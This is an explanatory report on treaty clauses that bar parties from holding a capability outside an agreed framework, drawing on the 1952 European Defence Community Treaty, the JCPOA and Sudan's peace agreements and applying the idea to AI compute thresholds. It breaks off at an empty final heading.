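# Treaty clauses that bar parties from keeping a capability outside an agreed framework

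## What an exclusive-commitment clause is

In 1952 six Western European states signed a treaty to merge their armies into a European Defence Community. A sentence in Article 9 reads, in the unofficial English translation in the U.S. Senate's *European Defense Community Treaty* (1952), "No member State shall recruit or maintain national armed forces", with an exception for the forces listed in Article 10. The signatories were agreeing to have almost no armies of their own. Their soldiers would serve in a common European force, and a government that raised a division outside it would break the treaty, whatever the division was for.

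An exclusive-commitment clause lets a party hold or use a capability only inside an agreed framework. The name is descriptive, not a settled term of treaty law. The capability need not be military; it can be a uranium mine or the computing power used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The framework can be a common force, as in 1952, an international agency, a set of declared sites or a licensing system.

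### The five parts

Anyone drafting such a clause has to supply five things, and the 1952 treaty has a version of each.

- The barred capability is what a party may no longer have on its own. In 1952 it was national armed forces.
- The framework is where the capability stays lawful. The treaty created "European Defence Forces", made up of contingents that the member states would hand over.
- The exceptions are the stated cases in which a party may keep the capability outside the framework. Article 10 left governments their troops for overseas territories, for example, and a bodyguard for the head of state. Where the list is complete, so that whatever is not on it is forbidden, it is a closed list.
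- The authority settles what the text leaves open, such as who may join, leave or draw on the framework. Here much of that work fell to a nine-member Commissariat, whose members could take no instructions from any government.
- The means of checking tells the other parties whether someone has kept something back. Article 76 gives the Commissariat "the necessary powers of inspection and supervision" and stops there. It stands in a chapter on the common forces, so a reader can fairly doubt that it reached troops outside them.

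The same treaty applied the idea differently to arms factories. Article 107 prohibited the production, import and export of war materiel unless the Commissariat granted a licence. Factories could stay in private hands, with only the licensing under common control. States that are unwilling to hand over a capability may still agree to ask permission before using it.

Six years earlier, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had drawn up a similar scheme for atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international agency with exclusive jurisdiction over every "intrinsically dangerous" operation, which covered raw materials, production plants and research in explosives. Other research and the safer kinds of power reactor would stay in national hands. The plan left nations room by limiting the definition of the barred capability, whereas the 1952 treaty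 banned armies in general and then listed exceptions. Both methods require a line between what is barred and what is allowed. The agency's charter could name the activities that were clearly dangerous and those that were clearly safe, but the committee counted the activities in between among the most difficult problems it was leaving to others.

### Caps, bans and non-proliferation rules

Most well-known arms control treaties work differently, and a drafter who borrows language from them needs to know what it was built to do.

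A numerical cap lets each party keep its own capability up to a limit. New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, obliged each side to "reduce and limit" its forces to set totals, as quoted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*. The totals included 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could arrange its forces as it wished within those limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Finding a missile therefore did not by itself show a violation. Inspectors had to count, and some of the counting rules were arbitrary. For example, a heavy bomber able to carry 16 to 20 weapons counted as one warhead. The treaty expired in February 2026. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced no arms control talks when they met in Shenzhen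 that November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

A total ban forbids everyone from having a capability, alone or jointly. In the best-known case, summarised on the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*, the parties have undertaken since 1975 never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The convention makes no exception for a shared laboratory. It does let states keep germs and toxins for protective and other peaceful purposes, in quantities that those purposes justify, so whether a laboratory complies depends on what it is for. An exclusive-commitment clause can avoid the need to judge purpose, because it depends on who holds the capability and where.

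A non-proliferation rule divides the parties into those that have the capability and those that may not acquire it. In Article I of the 1968 nuclear treaty, as given in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer such weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. The remaining parties promise not to acquire them. The nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals under national command, which an exclusive-commitment clause would forbid. Article 6 of the 1952 treaty, by contrast, stated that the treaty did not discriminate among its members.

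Real treaties mix these types. New START was a cap, but it also had a small rule of the exclusive kind, which required each side to keep its non-deployed missiles at specified facilities away from the deployment sites. Its cap of 800 launchers, deployed or not, was meant to make breakout harder. Breakout is a party's rush to acquire a forbidden capability before the others can stop it. A clause is best classified by what it lets a party do with the capability on its own. If it allows a limited amount, the clause is a cap, even if the treaty also provides for a joint commission and inspectors.

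### What states gain and what they give up

The 1946 committee first considered a lighter arrangement, in which nations would run their own reactors under inspection and promise not to put the plutonium in bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected this. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, and the committee concluded that no system of inspection could give reasonable security against its diversion. It also thought that a ban relying on good faith and policing would encourage secret evasion as long as nations kept competing in the field. It proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations altogether. A state without its own reactor cannot use one to make weapons in a crisis, so its neighbours do not have to prepare for that.

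The second gain is that violations are easier to detect. If only the agency may mine uranium, the committee argued, a mine opened by anyone else is a "red light" in itself, without any evidence of misuse. The same held for a reactor, or for any move towards building one. If nations could also mine uranium for peaceful use, an inspector who found a mine would have to work out where the ore was going.

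This argument is strong, but exclusivity only helps an inspector interpret a secret mine, not find it. Whether a party has left anything undeclared, which verification specialists call the question of completeness, is a separate problem. The committee could be hopeful about it because rich uranium deposits occur in relatively few places and geologists already knew a good deal about them. The same clause would be much less effective for a capability that fits inside an ordinary industrial building. Exceptions also make evidence harder to interpret. A French regiment outside the European force might have been a breach, or it might have been on its way to a garrison in Africa, and somebody would have had to check.

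The committee had another reason, which applies only where the framework does the dangerous work itself. It thought that an agency that only policed others would fall behind the technology and soon fail to recognise new ways of cheating, and that policing would not attract good scientists. A licensing body would have to hire or train its own technical staff, because the expertise stays with the firms and governments that apply to it.

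All of this is prediction, because neither scheme operated. The Soviet Union vetoed a version of the atomic plan at the United Nations. Four of the six signatories ratified the defence treaty, but France and Italy never completed ratification, according to ALCIDE (2025), a group of scholars and policymakers who want to revive the treaty.

The drawback for a state is that it comes to depend on the framework. If the 1952 treaty had taken effect, a government facing a serious emergency in an overseas territory would have had to ask the Commissariat for its own contingents back, and NATO's Supreme Commander would have had to agree. States also depend on one another not to interfere with the framework. Under the atomic plan, the agency's plants would still have stood on some nation's soil, where that nation could seize them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading plants and stockpiles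 to keep a strategic balance between countries, and it relied on a seizure being a clear signal of warlike intent. A state that has given up its own programme still needs a way to respond to that warning.

The burden is heaviest for the state that is ahead. The committee acknowledged that the United States would lose nearly everything that gave it its preferred position in atomic energy once the plan was in full operation. It is easier for a state that is behind to give up a programme it only might have had, though it may reasonably worry that the leader will keep the knowledge after surrendering the plants.

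Tightening the commitment too far can also defeat it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how a limit on AI development might be relaxed or ended, and argues that a party left with too little sovereignty becomes more likely to violate the agreement. Finke expects this to matter more for AI than in other fields, because governments' views of its risks and benefits are likely to change faster. Drafters therefore have some reason to include exceptions and a lawful way out, even though every exception makes a breach harder to recognise.

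### Training runs, FLOP and compute thresholds

To apply such a clause to AI, a drafter needs a capability that can be named and measured. Most proposals use training. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets or changes them. Engineers measure the size of a run by counting its arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). "Compute" is short for computing power.

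The work runs on AI chips, which are processors designed to perform huge numbers of these steps in parallel. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100, a chip made by the American company NVIDIA.

Chips matter so much because a large training run needs a great many of them to finish in a useful time. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ steps a second. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take it about 32 years, while ten thousand such chips, sharing the work without loss, would finish in 28 hours. The largest data centres now draw about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. Citing the research group Epoch AI, Finke puts the fastest planned construction time for one at 12 months, and notes that builders have finished a frontier data centre in about four. A data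 centre of that size is hard to hide, but whether the smallest run a treaty would want to catch is also hard to hide depends on where the treaty sets its threshold.

That line is the compute threshold, the number of FLOP above which a party must report a training run, must obtain a licence for it, or may not carry it out. If nobody may exceed the threshold, the clause is a total ban on large runs that leaves smaller ones free. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime of this sort. If parties may exceed it, but only with a licence or at an approved site, the clause is of the exclusive-commitment type. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, a draft treaty article published online, comes closer to this type, since it would let an international body monitor declared training runs and order a pause. Neither proposal binds any state.

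Even the regime in *The Closing Window* has an exclusive element, which applies to chips. It would track chip production closely so that new AI chips went only to monitored data centres. A state could own any number of these chips as long as it kept them within the framework. This rule is much closer to the 1946 treatment of uranium mines than a rule about training runs would be, because a chip in an unmonitored building would be a breach even if nobody had switched it on. A forbidden training run uses the same chips as permitted work, so *The Closing Window* calls for tamper-resistant hardware mechanisms that check what the chips are doing.

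FLOP counts are an imperfect proxy for the AI capabilities that worry people, because developers keep learning to get more out of the same amount of computation. Finke points out that a ceiling on training compute would not pause AI development even if it were below the amounts in common use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Some drafts therefore restrict research as well as computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict work on training methods that don't require monitored facilities and on improvements that sharply reduce the computing power a dangerous system needs.

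Drafters could try to ban the possession or use of a dangerous model without restricting its training. *The Closing Window* argues that this might prove prohibitively difficult to enforce, because once the model existed, the parties would have to monitor inference (the running of a trained model), either by detecting forbidden workloads or by confirming that chips ran only approved models. The paper concludes that never training the model would be far less burdensome.

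## A full example: the European Defence Community Treaty of 1952

In 1950 the United States and Britain wanted West Germany to rearm against the Soviet Union. France responded with the Pleven plan, which would have put German soldiers into a common European army of 100,000 under a supranational authority. The ALCIDE group's report, *Getting Serious about European Defence Integration* (Fabbrini, Goulard and colleagues, 2025), traces the treaty to that plan.

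The Belgian government explained its aims to parliament in a ratification bill, the Chambre des Représentants' *Projet de loi portant approbation des Actes internationaux suivants* (1953). It wanted more effective forces, a West Germany tied to the Western camp, and progress towards European unity without the risks of keeping national armies. The negotiators had first meant to pool a limited force as an experiment, but decided during the talks that this would not achieve their aims. They settled on an arrangement between merging the armies completely and simply placing them side by side.

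The treaty's unit structure reflects the compromise. The basic land unit, the groupement, had up to 13,000 men in peacetime, all from one country. The army corps, the level above, mixed nationalities, as did most of the supply services. A government that wanted its soldiers back could therefore have recalled whole formations that had trained together, but without much of their logistics. That lack of logistics gave the other members some protection against breakout.

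Belgium's Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, described the treaty as placing most of the national army in supranational forces for fifty years. The rest of the army stayed national under the exceptions.

### The ban and its exceptions

Article 9 bars a state from recruiting or maintaining national armed forces, so it could neither raise new units nor keep existing ones. The only exception is for the forces "provided for in Article 10", which makes Article 10 a closed list. In the U.S. Senate's English print, the list has four entries.

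- A state may keep forces intended for non-European territories that it has undertaken to defend, along with the units at home that support and relieve them.
- It may keep forces for international missions in Berlin, in Austria or under a United Nations decision. When the mission ends, it must disband them or hand them to the Community.
- The head of state's bodyguard stays national.
- A state may keep naval forces to protect its overseas territories and the sea routes to them, to carry out the missions above, or to meet NATO agreements that predate the treaty's entry into effect.

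The overseas exception depended on intention. For example, a French battalion in Marseille was lawful if it was waiting to relieve a garrison in Dakar, but otherwise it breached the treaty. The treaty did not expressly require governments to report which units were on overseas rotation. The exception for missions was easier to police because it ended with an event that everyone could see.

Under the naval exception, a colonial power with a large fleet could have kept much of it under national control, because Article 70 gave the common force only the formations guarding the sea approaches to the members' European territories. However, a state could not enlarge its national navy by signing a later NATO agreement.

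Article 11 separately allows states to keep police and gendarmerie (police organised on military lines) if these are "suitable exclusively for the maintenance of internal order". The ban in Article 9 makes an exception only for the forces covered by Article 10, so police and gendarmerie escape it only if they are not "armed forces", a term the treaty does not define. The test in Article 11 is instead what the force is suitable for, and its size and nature must not exceed what its mission requires. A gendarmerie with heavy tanks would plainly fail this test, but a very large one with rifles and lorries would be harder to judge.

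### A cap without a number

Under Article 10(5), the total volume of the excepted national forces must not be "so great as to compromise" a state's participation in the common force, which the governments fix by agreement. The article gives no figure for the excepted forces.

Plans for the common army put France's share at 14 of 43 divisions. On the most natural reading of the paragraph, France would have complied by delivering those divisions at full strength, whether it kept 50,000 soldiers for Africa or 500,000. The paragraph protects the common force from a shortage of men, but it does little to reassure a neighbour worried about a large national army.

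Proving a breach would also have been difficult. If the French divisions ran short of officers, the cause might be the overseas garrisons or, equally, a tight budget or poor recruitment. The Commissariat would have had to show which it was, and could have done so only after the common force had weakened. Article 10(5) does not name anyone to decide the point, so a dispute would have gone through the treaty's general procedure for breaches.

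The same paragraph let governments exchange individual soldiers between the European contingents and their national forces, provided that this caused no "diminution" of the European forces. If "diminution" referred only to numbers, a state could have moved its best-trained men into its national army and sent recruits to replace them.

One argument for the vague wording is that it would have let a colonial power reinforce a garrison in a crisis without amending the treaty. Changing a fixed ceiling in the text would have required an amendment ratified by all six states. The treaty was more specific about the contingents. Article 15 required an agreed plan for them, which could be changed only by a unanimous vote in the Council, where each government had one representative. A drafter who wanted a firmer limit on the excepted forces could have set numbers for them in the same plan.

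### Taking troops back

A state could also draw on troops it had already handed over. Articles 12 to 14 cover three situations, with different rules on consent.

| Situation | Whose consent the state needs | The Council's part |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances, actual or threatened, in the state's European territory (Article 12) | Nobody's; the Commissariat must release the troops on request | It receives notice |
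| A serious emergency in an overseas territory (Article 13) | NATO's Supreme Commander | It receives notice, then votes on how to settle the consequences |
| An international mission outside the members' European territories (Article 14) | NATO's Supreme Commander, and the Council by a two-thirds majority | It votes on the release and on how to settle the consequences |

In each case the state could recall only the part of its own contingents that it needed. Its own law governed how it used troops recalled to deal with unrest at home. Troops released for an overseas emergency or a mission left the Community's authority until the state returned them.

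Under the treaty, this happens when the troops are no longer needed, but the text sets no deadline and does not specify who decides. A state fighting a long colonial war could have kept its contingents for years. The other members' main leverage was the vote on the military, economic and financial consequences, but in an overseas emergency that vote could not stop the release.

The vote mattered more for a mission. A qualified majority needed either five of the six states or states that supplied two-thirds of the contributions. The treaty initially gave France, West Germany and Italy a weight of 3 out of 14 each, so any two of them could have blocked a release, but no single state could.

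### Licensing arms production

Article 107 dealt with weapons, and worked in five steps.

1. It banned the production of war materiel, its import from and export to countries outside the Community, measures directly concerning arms factories, the making of prototypes, and technical research on war materiel.
2. Annex I defined war materiel. It ran from machine guns and tanks to warships, military aircraft and atomic weapons, and took in components and machine tools that had no other use. The Council could change the annex by a two-thirds majority.
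3. The Commissariat could license any of the banned activities. It had three months from the treaty's entry into effect to send the Council draft procedures, and could grant authorisations in the meantime.
4. The article set different conditions for different kinds of licence.
5. The Court, which the Community shared with the European Coal and Steel Community, could fine violators at the Commissariat's request.

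Under the fourth step, the Commissariat had to grant a licence for research and prototypes unless it thought the work might endanger the Community's internal security, or unless the Council had unanimously directed otherwise. It had more discretion over exports, which had to fit the Community's needs, security and international commitments.

The treaty provided for two general licences, which are standing permissions for a whole class of activity. One covered arms for the national forces that remained outside the common army. The Commissariat had to issue this licence and ensure that holders did not use it "beyond their needs", though the treaty did not define "needs". This gave the Community a second means of control over the excepted forces, through their supplies. The other licence covered listed products for civilian purposes, provided that holders used them for nothing else, so an explosives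 firm that served quarries, for example, would not have had to apply for every batch.

New plants making propellant for military use faced stricter conditions. The Commissariat could license one only in territory that the governments had agreed on, and had to appoint a permanent inspector to it. Placing an inspector there was sensible because all guns and rockets need propellant. Short-range anti-aircraft missiles came under the same procedure. The strictest rule applied to the weapons in a second list, Annex II, which the Commissariat could license in "strategically exposed areas" only if the Council agreed unanimously.

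Fines for unlicensed production or trade could reach 50 times the value of the goods, so a firm caught making $2,000 worth of machine guns could be fined up to $100,000. For repeated or very serious offences, the Court could double the maximum or raise it to $1 million. Research and prototypes have no obvious market price, so the maximum fine for them was a flat $100,000, or $1 million in the worst cases. That might have deterred a private firm, but it was small compared with the cost of developing a major weapon. A government that ordered the work itself faced a separate procedure with no fines.

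The English print also shows how easily errors can enter a technical annex. Annex I exempts some chemicals with mainly civilian uses. The English version exempts hydrogen peroxide at concentrations below 99%, while the French text exempts peroxide below 60% and nitric acid below 99%. Someone seems to have dropped a line and joined the two entries. The error matters because concentrated peroxide is a rocket propellant. Article 130 would have settled the conflict in favour of the original text, but a firm working from the translation could have broken the rule in good faith.

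### Annex II and the French atomic programme

The U.S. Senate's print omits Annex II, with a note that no English version was available, but the French text includes it. The annex covers atomic, chemical and biological weapons, long-range and guided missiles, certain naval mines, larger warships and military aircraft. Some of its limits are easy to measure. For example, an anti-aircraft missile is excluded from the list if it is no more than 2 metres long and 30 centimetres across, flies no faster than 660 metres a second and no further than 32 kilometres, and carries no more than 22.5 kilograms of warhead and explosive.

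The annex's atomic weapons category covers finished weapons and any part or substance specially designed or essential for one. Nuclear fuel produced in excess of 500 grams in any year automatically counts as such a substance, so an inspector would not have had to show that anyone intended to build a bomb. "Nuclear fuel" here means plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium-235, including the uranium-235 in uranium enriched above 2.1% by weight. The annex excludes civilian and scientific uses from its other categories, but not from the atomic one.

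The limit of 500 grams a year was very low. As a rule of thumb, a reactor running on natural uranium makes about a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so a reactor of about 1.4 megawatts running all year would have reached the limit. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained roughly 6 kilograms, which would take twelve years to produce at that rate. In July 1952, some weeks after the signing, the French parliament approved a plan for much larger reactors to produce plutonium. Under the treaty, those reactors could not have run as planned without a licence.

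The treaty did not necessarily ban a French bomb. The unanimity rule applied only in strategically exposed areas, which Article 107 does not identify. Plutonium for civilian use could have come under the general licence for civilian products. France might even have argued that its national forces overseas needed atomic weapons, and claimed the general licence for those forces' arms. The Commissariat would then have had to decide whether the need was real. In practice, the treaty would have moved the decision from the French government to the Commissariat, a large concession for a state considering its own deterrent.

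West Germany's position was clearer, but it was set out in documents alongside the treaty's main text. The Chambre des Représentants bill lists a separate accord on propellant plants and an exchange of letters with Bonn about Article 107. In his letter of 27 May 1952, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer accepted that the Federal Republic lay in a strategically exposed area. He agreed that the Commissariat would license no Annex II weapons there without a general directive from the Council, and offered to prevent research on them unless the Community asked for it. In return, he expected German contingents to receive such weapons on terms no worse than those for other members' contingents. He added that West Germany did not regard this as discrimination. Article 6 ruled out discrimination among members, and the geographical wording let the other governments restrict one member without naming it.

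Both annexes deal with the production of atomic weapons, although Fabbrini and colleagues list nuclear weapons among the subjects the treaty does not address. They are right that the treaty offers no common nuclear deterrent.

### Checking and enforcement

The Commissariat had stronger powers over firms than over governments. Under Article 108 it could write directly to a company for information about listed war materiel, as long as it kept the government informed, and could send its own agents to verify the answer. A firm that did not answer or knowingly lied faced a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. The Court could add a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. On site, the agents had the same powers that national law gave to officials of comparable departments, so inspections might have been more thorough in some countries than in others.

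Article 114 required governments to give the Commissariat all the information it needed for its work. The Commissariat could also ask a government to carry out a check, and could have its own agents take part if it gave reasons. This arrangement was weak when the government itself was suspected of a breach.

A government that thought the Commissariat did not need the information it had requested had ten days to ask the Court for a ruling, and could withhold the information until the Court decided. Appeals normally had no such effect. Under Article 59, a state had to carry out a decision while challenging it, unless the Court ordered otherwise. The difference was justified because the Court could annul a bad order but could not undo the disclosure of a military secret. However, withholding information could delay an investigation. The Court had to treat the case as urgent, but the article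 set no deadline, and a few weeks might be enough to send a suspicious regiment overseas, where an exception covered it.

If the Commissariat found that a state had broken the treaty, Article 117 gave the state a month to comment. If the two still disagreed after another month, either could go to the Court, which again had to treat the matter as urgent. Under Article 65, another member could bring a dispute about the treaty's application to the Court on its own. None of these articles attached a fine, suspension or other penalty to a judgment against a state. Under Article 117 the Council was told of the Court's decision, and any further pressure would have had to be political.

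Inspections of suppliers were therefore more likely to expose a hidden division than inspections of barracks. A new division would need new rifles, and the Commissariat could question the factory directly. This check also had a gap, because Article 107 covered producing and importing weapons but not keeping them. A division armed from old stocks would not have appeared in the licensing records.

### Why France rejected its own proposal

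The French government's ratification bill, the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi tendant à autoriser la ratification du traité* (1953), came before the deputies on 29 January 1953. West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg had ratified by April 1954. On 30 August 1954 the French assembly voted 319 to 264 for a procedural motion that postponed ratification indefinitely.

Fabbrini and colleagues give several reasons. The elections of June 1951 had weakened the parties that favoured European integration and strengthened the Gaullists and the Communists, who opposed the common army. Some opponents rejected German rearmament in any form. Others objected to the supranational institutions, feared the United States would dominate the army through NATO, or thought the treaty would damage France's relationship with Britain. Stalin had died in 1953, and a Soviet attack seemed less likely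 than it had in 1951.

Better drafting could have met only some of these objections. No wording would have satisfied a deputy who wanted no German soldiers at all, but the complaints about sovereignty and NATO had a basis in the text. France would have needed the consent of NATO's Supreme Commander to withdraw its own troops for a colonial emergency, and he would have had full command of the European forces in wartime. France also had more to lose than West Germany, which had no army to give up. Fabbrini and colleagues do not list the limit on nuclear fuel among the opponents' arguments, so nothing in their account suggests that it decided the vote.

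Under Article 132 the treaty would take effect only once all six signatories had ratified it, so a single parliament could delay it, which gave opponents time. If ratifications were still missing after six months, the governments that had ratified were to consult one another. That date passed in November 1952, before any parliament had completed its approval. By the time of the French vote the treaty was more than two years old, and part of the original case for it had weakened. Because Article 132 set no final deadline, Fabbrini and colleagues can argue that France and Italy could still bring the treaty into force by ratifying it now.

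### What replaced the treaty

The French vote did not prevent German rearmament. Britain's foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, proposed a compromise, and in October 1954 the governments revised the 1948 Brussels Treaty, which had allied Britain, France and the Benelux countries. West Germany and Italy joined the resulting Western European Union (WEU), and West Germany entered NATO in 1955. *Collective defence and armaments control* (Dumoulin, 2016) describes the accompanying controls.

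In Protocol III to the revised treaty, West Germany undertook not to manufacture nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The protocol also controlled some conventional weapons, namely guided missiles, strategic bombers and warships. Protocol IV set up an Agency for the Control of Armaments to monitor these undertakings and to check the quantities of arms that all members held on the European mainland. The checks covered all members partly to avoid singling out West Germany.

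Under this commitment, unlike the 1952 treaty, members kept their national armies and the production ban applied to only one of them. It required much less of France, which no longer had to place its army in a common force or seek a licence for its plutonium.

The agency had trouble from the start. It sent out questionnaires and relied on the members' goodwill to answer them. It could not inspect installations under NATO authority and could only review documents that NATO supplied about them. Many of these sites were excluded from inspection as a result, and most were in West Germany, the main subject of the controls. Britain refused to allow any checks on its depots on the mainland, while France and Italy insisted on advance notice. According to Dumoulin, these countries had not ratified the convention meant to ensure that the agency's controls were effective and followed due process of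 law. The agency did not receive the data for its tables of manpower and armaments until 1964, nine years after the protocols entered into force.

Dumoulin judges the conventional controls only a partial success, and even that seems generous. The agency's inspectors could not enter most of the relevant sites, so they learned little from finding nothing. We therefore cannot tell from the agency's record whether West Germany kept its promises because of the agency or because NATO membership and its own politics gave it reasons to.

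The protocols included a procedure for loosening the restrictions. West Germany could request a change to the list of conventional weapons if NATO's Supreme Commander recommended it. Between 1958 and 1984, members used this clause 13 times to allow warships and gradually relax the bans on guided missiles and influence mines, which explode when a ship passes nearby. All three categories had appeared in Annex II in 1952. The changes went through the WEU's institutions, so the other members knew what West Germany was newly allowed to build. They also had a reason to agree, because NATO wanted strong German conventional forces facing the Warsaw Pact.

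On 27 June 1984 the WEU's Permanent Council repealed the remaining limits on conventional production and decided to abolish the agency. Controls on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons passed to Euratom, the European atomic energy body, and to other international arrangements.

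## Writing the prohibition

A drafter first has to choose the verb that defines the prohibited act. Article 9 of the 1952 treaty barred states from having armies, while Article 107 restricted making and trading in arms but not keeping them. The drafter then has to settle whom the clause binds, what limit it sets, what happens to existing stocks, and how to stop a party from getting the same result through outsiders.

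### What to bar

A ban on possession is the broadest option, because it covers a weapon whether the party built it, bought it or already had it. It requires a count of what each party held when the treaty took effect. A ban on production is easier to police, because factories have fixed locations and identifiable suppliers, but it does not cover existing stockpiles.

A ban on an activity suits equipment that also has permitted uses. It does not cover idle equipment, so a party could build a plant and leave it switched off until a crisis. A narrower version bars the activity everywhere except at a named place.

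Drafters can combine these. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version of the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme to the United Nations in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) called for penalties for possessing a bomb, possessing or separating material fit for one, running a dangerous project without a licence, seizing the agency's plants, and wilfully interfering with its work. The last two offences matter where the framework itself holds the capability, because a party can then acquire it by seizing a plant. Baruch estimated that a state that did so might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A state starting from nothing might need several years.

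### One site for enrichment in Iran

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need about 3 to 5%, and bombs about 90%. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level.

In the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran agreed with six world powers and the European Union that for 15 years Natanz would be the "sole location" for all its "enrichment related" work, including research and development (Annex I, paragraph 72). An interim deal of 2013 had been looser. It required "No new locations for the enrichment", according to the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, which let Iran keep enriching at Fordow, a second plant built into a mountain.

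Under the 2015 wording, Iran was in breach if inspectors found it enriching uranium anywhere else in the country, whatever the level of enrichment or the reason it gave.

Annex I does not define "enrichment related", and some of its other paragraphs allow such work away from Natanz. For example, Iran could test centrifuges mechanically at the Tehran Research Centre, and its universities could model new types by computer. Read literally, paragraph 72 forbids both. The participants' Joint Commission, which handled disputes, would presumably have let the specific permissions prevail. The drafters could have avoided the problem by using the wording in paragraph 31, which confines centrifuges to the locations and activities "specified under this JCPOA".

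The boundary of the permitted place was also vague. The main text confines enrichment to the Natanz "facility", while the annex confines it to the Natanz "site" and gives no map or coordinates. A new hall dug a kilometre from the old one might have been inside the site but outside the facility.

On its own, the clause would have let Iran enrich any amount of uranium to any level at Natanz. The deal therefore added other limits:

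- no more than 5,060 working centrifuges at Natanz, all of the basic IR-1 type, for 10 years
- enrichment to no more than 3.67%, for 15 years
- a stock of no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges process) at that level, or the equivalent in other forms, for 15 years
- no uranium enrichment and no nuclear material at Fordow, for 15 years

These periods ran from January 2016, so the cap on centrifuges would have lapsed five years before the site clause. Once the cap lapsed, the number of centrifuges would have depended on Iran's own long-term plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, was to check each year that Iran was following the plan.

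The clause no longer has any practical effect. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% at the time, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026). That stock contained about 35 times as much uranium-235 as the 300-kilogram limit allowed. UN sanctions returned that September over Iran's objections. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026, and in late November Iran and the United States were still exchanging messages through mediators.

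Also in November, i24NEWS's *وكالة الطاقة الذرية تدق ناقوس الخطر بشأن منشأة إيرانية لتخصيب اليورانيوم* described a confidential IAEA report that Reuters had seen. Iran had declared an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but had not let the agency inspect it. The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Under the 2015 wording, any enrichment at Isfahan would have been a breach because of the location alone.

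A new deal might bring back some of the old limits. *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) relays an unconfirmed Al Arabiya report that Washington had accepted enrichment to 3.67% on Iranian soil. A few days later, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said the two sides had not discussed the details of the nuclear issue (*Baghaei*, Report.az, 2026).

### Whom the clause binds

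A government can comply with limits on its own army and still rely on allied forces. In Sudan's civil war, both the government and the main southern rebel force, the Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA), had allied militias. The *Agreement on Security Arrangements During the Interim Period* (2003) recognised two armies, the government's and the SPLA, until the South had voted on whether to secede. Article 7(a) barred any armed group "allied to either party" from operating "outside the two forces". The text became part of the Comprehensive Peace Agreement, which the two sides signed on 9 January 2005.

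Naming the two forces made monitoring more practical, because monitors could ask whose orders a militia commander took without having to establish the militia's purpose.

The prohibition was weak partly because the 2003 text does not define "allied", so a party that wanted to keep a militia in reserve could deny the alliance. Each party gave the ceasefire committee its own list of aligned groups, and the groups objected, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Military Reform*. Article 7(a) also provides that no allied group "shall be allowed to operate" without specifying who must stop it, and the militias had not signed.

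A second text, the *Agreement on Permanent Ceasefire and Security Arrangements Implementation Modalities* (2004), filled some of these gaps. It set up a committee with three members from each side and a UN observer. The committee was to establish how many fighters and weapons the groups had. Within six months of the peace agreement, the committee was to ensure that every fighter could choose a side, and within twelve it was to finish incorporating those who qualified. The others would move into the civil service or civilian institutions. The new text also dropped the word "allied" from the rule that no other group could keep "a separate existence outside the command" of the two armies.

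The clause was partly successful. On 8 January 2006, a day before the twelve months ran out, the South Sudan Defence Forces agreed to merge with the SPLA. The group was an umbrella organisation for most of the militias that had sided with the government, and Sudan Tribune's *Main southern militia joins SPLA* (2006) described it as the South's largest militia. The preamble to the *Juba Declaration on Unity and Integration* (2006), which recorded the merger, refers to the peace agreement's rules on other armed groups, so the negotiators had the clause in mind. It is harder to tell how much the clause influenced them, because the SPLA also had a new leader, Salva Kiir, after John Garang's death in July 2005.

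Some fighters stayed out of the merger. Young's *South Sudan Defence Forces* maps the areas where other armed groups were operating in September 2006, eight months after the deadline. *Juba Declaration has collapsed*, a Sudan Tribune opinion article hostile to the merger, claims that 250 Defence Forces officers rejected it and chose their own chief of staff.

The clause also did not provide for soldiers who belonged to a recognised army but came from the other side of the border. Sudan Tribune (2026) carried a complaint that the peace agreement treated the SPLA as a southern force and ignored thousands of its fighters from South Kordofan and Blue Nile, which are in the north. Fighting broke out again in South Kordofan in June 2011, a month before the South became independent. A clause should provide for the people and equipment left on each side if the framework might split.

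Companies raise a similar problem. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treated private and government uranium mining as equally illegal, but it expected the agency to license nations and leave them to deal with their own firms. Baruch suggested that individuals could also be punished, on the principles of the Nuremberg trials.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model for covering conduct abroad. It requires each party to prohibit anyone on its territory from doing what the treaty bans, and to extend its criminal law to its own nationals elsewhere. Without such a rule, an AI company could comply at home and rent chips for a forbidden training run in a country outside the treaty.

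### Where the line falls

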